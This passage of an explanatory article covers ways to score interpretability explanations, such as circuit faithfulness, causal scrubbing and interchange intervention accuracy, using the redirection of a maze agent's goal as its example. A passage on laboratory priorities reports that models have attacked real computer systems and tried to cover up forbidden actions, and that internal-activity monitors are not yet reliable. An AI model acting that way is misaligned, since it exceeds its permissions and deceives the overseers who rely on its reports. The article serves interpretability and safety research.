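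Some researchers use "completeness" for a simpler test of necessity. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because removing it does as much damage as removing the whole model. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, turn this around so that a higher score is better, and call it *kill*:

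$$\text{Kill}(C) = \frac{F(M) - F(M \setminus C)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

Here $F(\varnothing)$ is the score after they patch all the candidate components with activity from an alternative prompt.

A high kill score could come from damaging something that every task needs. A channel that lets the mouse see walls would score well, for example, though it says nothing about what the mouse is heading for. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the average damage to other tasks, to get a score called *net*:

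$$\text{Net}(C) = \min\{1, \text{Kill}(C)\} - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max\{0, \text{Kill}_j(C)\}$$

$T$ is the set of other tasks. For an agent, these could be reaching different targets in the same mazes.

Even necessity tests can mislead when backups exist. In GPT-2's name task, patching the primary heads lowered the model's preference by 0.14, while patching their backups lowered it by 0.74. Vaidyanathan and colleagues then averaged over tests that held some later components at their normal values to keep them from compensating. The primary heads now scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

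### Benchmark scores and their weaknesses

By these measures, automated searches now do very well on some tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compared methods using circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of a model. One score, CMD, is the average gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1. On the name task, random circuits scored about 0.7, and the best methods scored between 0.01 and 0.03 on each of four models. On a harder set of science questions, the best score was 0.18.

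Their other score, CPR, is the average faithfulness, so overshooting raises it. One method scored 3.20 on the name task, so its circuits preferred the correct name about three times as strongly as the full model did. Arad and colleagues suggest using CPR to find components that make a model perform well, and CMD to explain the whole algorithm. Similarly, a raw success rate for redirection rewards an exaggerated edit, while the distance from the natural ceiling penalizes it.

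Both averages give as much weight to circuits that contain half the model as to much smaller ones, although almost any circuit-finding method does well with half the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a summary that gives small circuits more weight. Faithfulness scores can also change substantially depending on how researchers remove the rest of the model. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) examines this problem by testing the same attention heads with several removal methods.

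### Causal scrubbing as a score

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, set a stricter test. They start from a hypothesis about what information each part of a network carries. They then replace the activity of each part with activity from other inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is true, and scramble the parts that it treats as irrelevant. The score is the share of performance that survives:

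$$\text{Recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L$ is the network's prediction error, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the error when its outputs are paired with the wrong inputs. If the error is 2.0 with random pairing, 0.5 for the intact model and 0.8 after scrubbing, the hypothesis recovers 80% of the gap between random pairing and the intact model.

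Scrambling the other channels is a good test of feature completeness because it will hurt the mouse's performance if any of them also carry the cheese's location. Mini's team ran a version of this test but measured how much the moves changed, not how much performance remained. A high score is impressive only if the hypothesis allows a lot of scrambling, because a researcher who claims that every part of the network matters and that no two inputs are equivalent will scramble nothing and recover 100%.

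Scores tend to fall as tests get stricter. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that even one condition of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy than a test that replaces activity with its average. Activation patching was easier than the averaging test but led to less satisfying circuits. An 85% score on one of these tests may therefore mean much less than 85% on another.

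### Interchange intervention accuracy

The theory of *causal abstraction*, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out in general form, concerns when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network. Roughly, changing a variable in the algorithm should have the same effect as changing the matching feature in the network. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is how often this happens:

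$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[N(x_i \mid x_i') = A(x_i \mid x_i')\right]$$

$N(x \mid x')$ is the network's output on input $x$ after researchers patch in the feature's value from $x'$. $A(x \mid x')$ is the algorithm's output after the same swap. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't.

An edit that redirects the mouse in 60% of mazes could have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) near 100%, because IIA measures how often the mouse does what the proposed algorithm predicts. Suppose the algorithm is "go to the cheese if it is within ten squares of the corner, and otherwise go to the corner". If researchers patch in a distant cheese location and the mouse goes to the corner, redirection has failed, but the algorithm's prediction was correct. The team would have explained the failures too, which seems closer to explaining the agent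 than making the edit stronger to raise the redirection rate.

Researchers often have to search for the feature that matches a variable. On *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), distributed alignment search (DAS) did best because it trains on examples of the desired effect, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than single neurons. But a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is weaker evidence of a match when the search has more freedom.

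### How a score of 100% can be empty

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved an extreme version of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Before patching, a method such as DAS uses a reversible map to re-express a layer's activations so that certain coordinates stand for the algorithm's variables. DAS normally uses a rotation, which is linear. Sutter and colleagues allowed any reversible map and proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some map gives a perfect match.

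The main assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that for any output, some pattern of activity in each layer can produce it. A flexible enough map can then translate the activity for each input directly into whatever activity makes the later layers produce the algorithm's answer, so the map does the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

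The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but the experiments also included networks that don't. With a nonlinear map, Sutter and colleagues reached an IIA above 80% on a small network with random weights, and 100% on the name task in untrained language models. They could also align the algorithm with two small trained models that never learned the task. But IIA was low when the test sentences used names that weren't in the training sentences. Testing on new examples therefore helps if they are different enough from the training examples.

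One solution is to restrict researchers to linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that nobody had found a variable in a pretrained large language model that needed a nonlinear map, though small networks trained to repeat sequences seem to have such variables. Since most of the agents in redirection studies are also small, a linear search might miss some of their goal features. Sutter and colleagues think researchers will have to decide case by case, and they don't offer a principled way to trade accuracy against complexity.

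The problem is less serious for simple edits, because writing one number into a visible cheese channel leaves little room for the edit to compute a route by itself. An elaborate edit trained on thousands of mazes could learn to compute routes, and it could also succeed through the wrong mechanism. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many methods produce plausible explanations even for random networks. Their warning suggests a useful control, in which researchers run the same search on an untrained copy of the agent. If they can redirect that copy equally well, the success rate reflects the edit more than the agent's goal.

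### Statistical tests of a circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced cutoffs with statistical tests. For equivalence, they compared the circuit's score with the full model's on each example. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's, the starting assumption is

$$\left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < \epsilon$$

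with $\epsilon = 0.1$, so each should beat the other about half the time. For independence, they removed the circuit and tested whether the remaining network's performance still had any statistical relationship with the full model's. For minimality, they added random connections to the circuit and checked that each original connection mattered more than the random ones did.

Shi and colleagues tried these tests on six circuits. Two circuits that engineers had built into networks passed all three. A circuit for repeating earlier text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing code documentation passed only minimality. The GPT-2 name circuit and a GPT-2 circuit for comparing years failed all three. Removing about 20% of the connections in the name circuit, or half of those in the year circuit, had little effect on faithfulness.

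The two GPT-2 circuits still did better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits beat 100 random ones of the same size. Beating a random baseline is necessary, but circuits with obvious faults can do it easily.

A redirection study should reverse the logic of the equivalence test. In that test, a circuit passes when the data don't show a difference, so a small study makes passing easier, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a bad circuit would pass. A team that claims its edit matches the natural ceiling should start by assuming that the edit is worse by, say, 5 points or more, and collect enough data to reject that assumption.

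### What counting trials can and cannot establish

If an edit has a failure rate of $p$, the chance that it never fails in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 0.05:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is probably below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the maze determines the outcome, repeated runs in the same maze add no evidence, so 300 runs without a failure in 30 mazes count as 30 trials and show only that the failure rate is probably below 9.5%.

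The limit also applies only to environments like those in the test. If every test maze has its corner far from the fork, 300 successes don't show how often the edit works in mazes where the corner is nearby. A few failures can also matter a lot if they are concentrated in one kind of maze. Suppose an edit fails in 20 of 1,000 mazes. If the failures are scattered at random, its success rate in other mazes should be about 98%. But if all 20 are among the 25 mazes where the fork is close to the corner, its success rate in such mazes is 20%. In a new set where half the mazes are of this kind, the overall rate would fall to 60%.

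Concentrated failures may reveal a second goal, especially if the agent keeps ending up at the same kind of place. Arghal and colleagues, for example, put a useless key in their grids. The language model rarely detoured toward the key, but when two routes were equally short, it favored the one with the key.

Researchers can also find patterns in the failures that are due to chance. If 20 failures are scattered at random over 1,000 mazes, the chance that three or more fall in a particular group of 25 is about 1%. A team that checks 20 unrelated groups has about a one in five chance of finding such a cluster, so it should confirm any pattern on new mazes.

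Some failures may be too rare for sampling to reveal. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, hopes to estimate their probability from the structure a network learns in training. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026), this could work without a single example of the failure. If it does, researchers could estimate how often an unseen drive would take over, which they can't learn from a redirection rate. But the approach still lacks several of its main components.

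### How laboratories use partial explanations

Two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems where it could measure progress (Smith, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team made a similar announcement a year later and now favors research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

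One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only their outputs may miss problems. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. Lindsey doesn't set a percentage at which an explanation becomes good enough, but the practical test is whether it catches problems that other methods miss.

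By that standard, an edit that works 60% of the time could be useful for steering if failures are harmless and easy to notice. At least one of three attempts would redirect the coin-toss agent about 94% of the time, since $1 - 0.4^3 \approx 0.94$. Retrying would not help with the all-or-nothing agent in the 40% of mazes where the edit always fails.

To predict an agent's behavior, we also have to explain its failures. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict a new kind of mistake. Because the circuit finds the right name by ruling out the one that appears twice, they added a sentence that repeated the other name. GPT-2 then gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated the name that was already duplicated. They admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. Even so, predicting a failure is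 better evidence of understanding than a few more points of faithfulness.

Ruling out other goals is the hardest use of a redirection rate, and no rate is high enough for it, because an undetected goal could still control the agent's behavior in a new environment.

### A worked checklist

The table uses invented results to show what a study could report alongside its success rate. Each rate is the share of 1,000 new mazes, with one episode per maze.

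| What to report | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Success rate of the edit | 82% (95% interval: 80% to 84%) |
| Baseline with no edit and no target at the chosen square | 9% |
| Baseline with an equal edit to random features | 10% |
| Natural ceiling | 86%, which is 4 points above the edit (95% interval: 2 to 6) |
| Mazes where the edit and the real target have the same outcome | 900 |
| Success with the real target after removing its location from the known features | 24% |
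| Success at reaching other targets after the same removal | 97% of normal |
| Largest completeness gap found by a deliberate search | 31 points |
| Mazes where only the edit fails | 70, of which 52 are among the 90 mazes with the old target next to the fork |
| Where the agent goes when the real target fails to attract it | The corner in 128 of 140 mazes |
| Destinations predicted before the edit | 91% correct |
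| Same search on an untrained copy of the agent | 10% success |

With a normalized score of 0.95, this team could claim to steer the agent almost as well as moving the real target does. The unedited agent also relies on the known features, because removing the target's location from them eliminates 81% of the target's effect, (86 − 24)/(86 − 9), while barely affecting the agent's ability to reach other places.

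The team shouldn't claim feature completeness. The agent still finds the real target in 24% of mazes without the known features, and the deliberate search found a large completeness gap. The edit's extra failures also cluster where the old target is next to the fork, as they would if missed features still drew the agent toward that target. The team also hasn't established goal completeness. The corner accounts for most of the cases where the real target failed to attract the agent, but the team would still have to explain the other 12 and test the agent in environments that might activate a drive the team hasn't seen.
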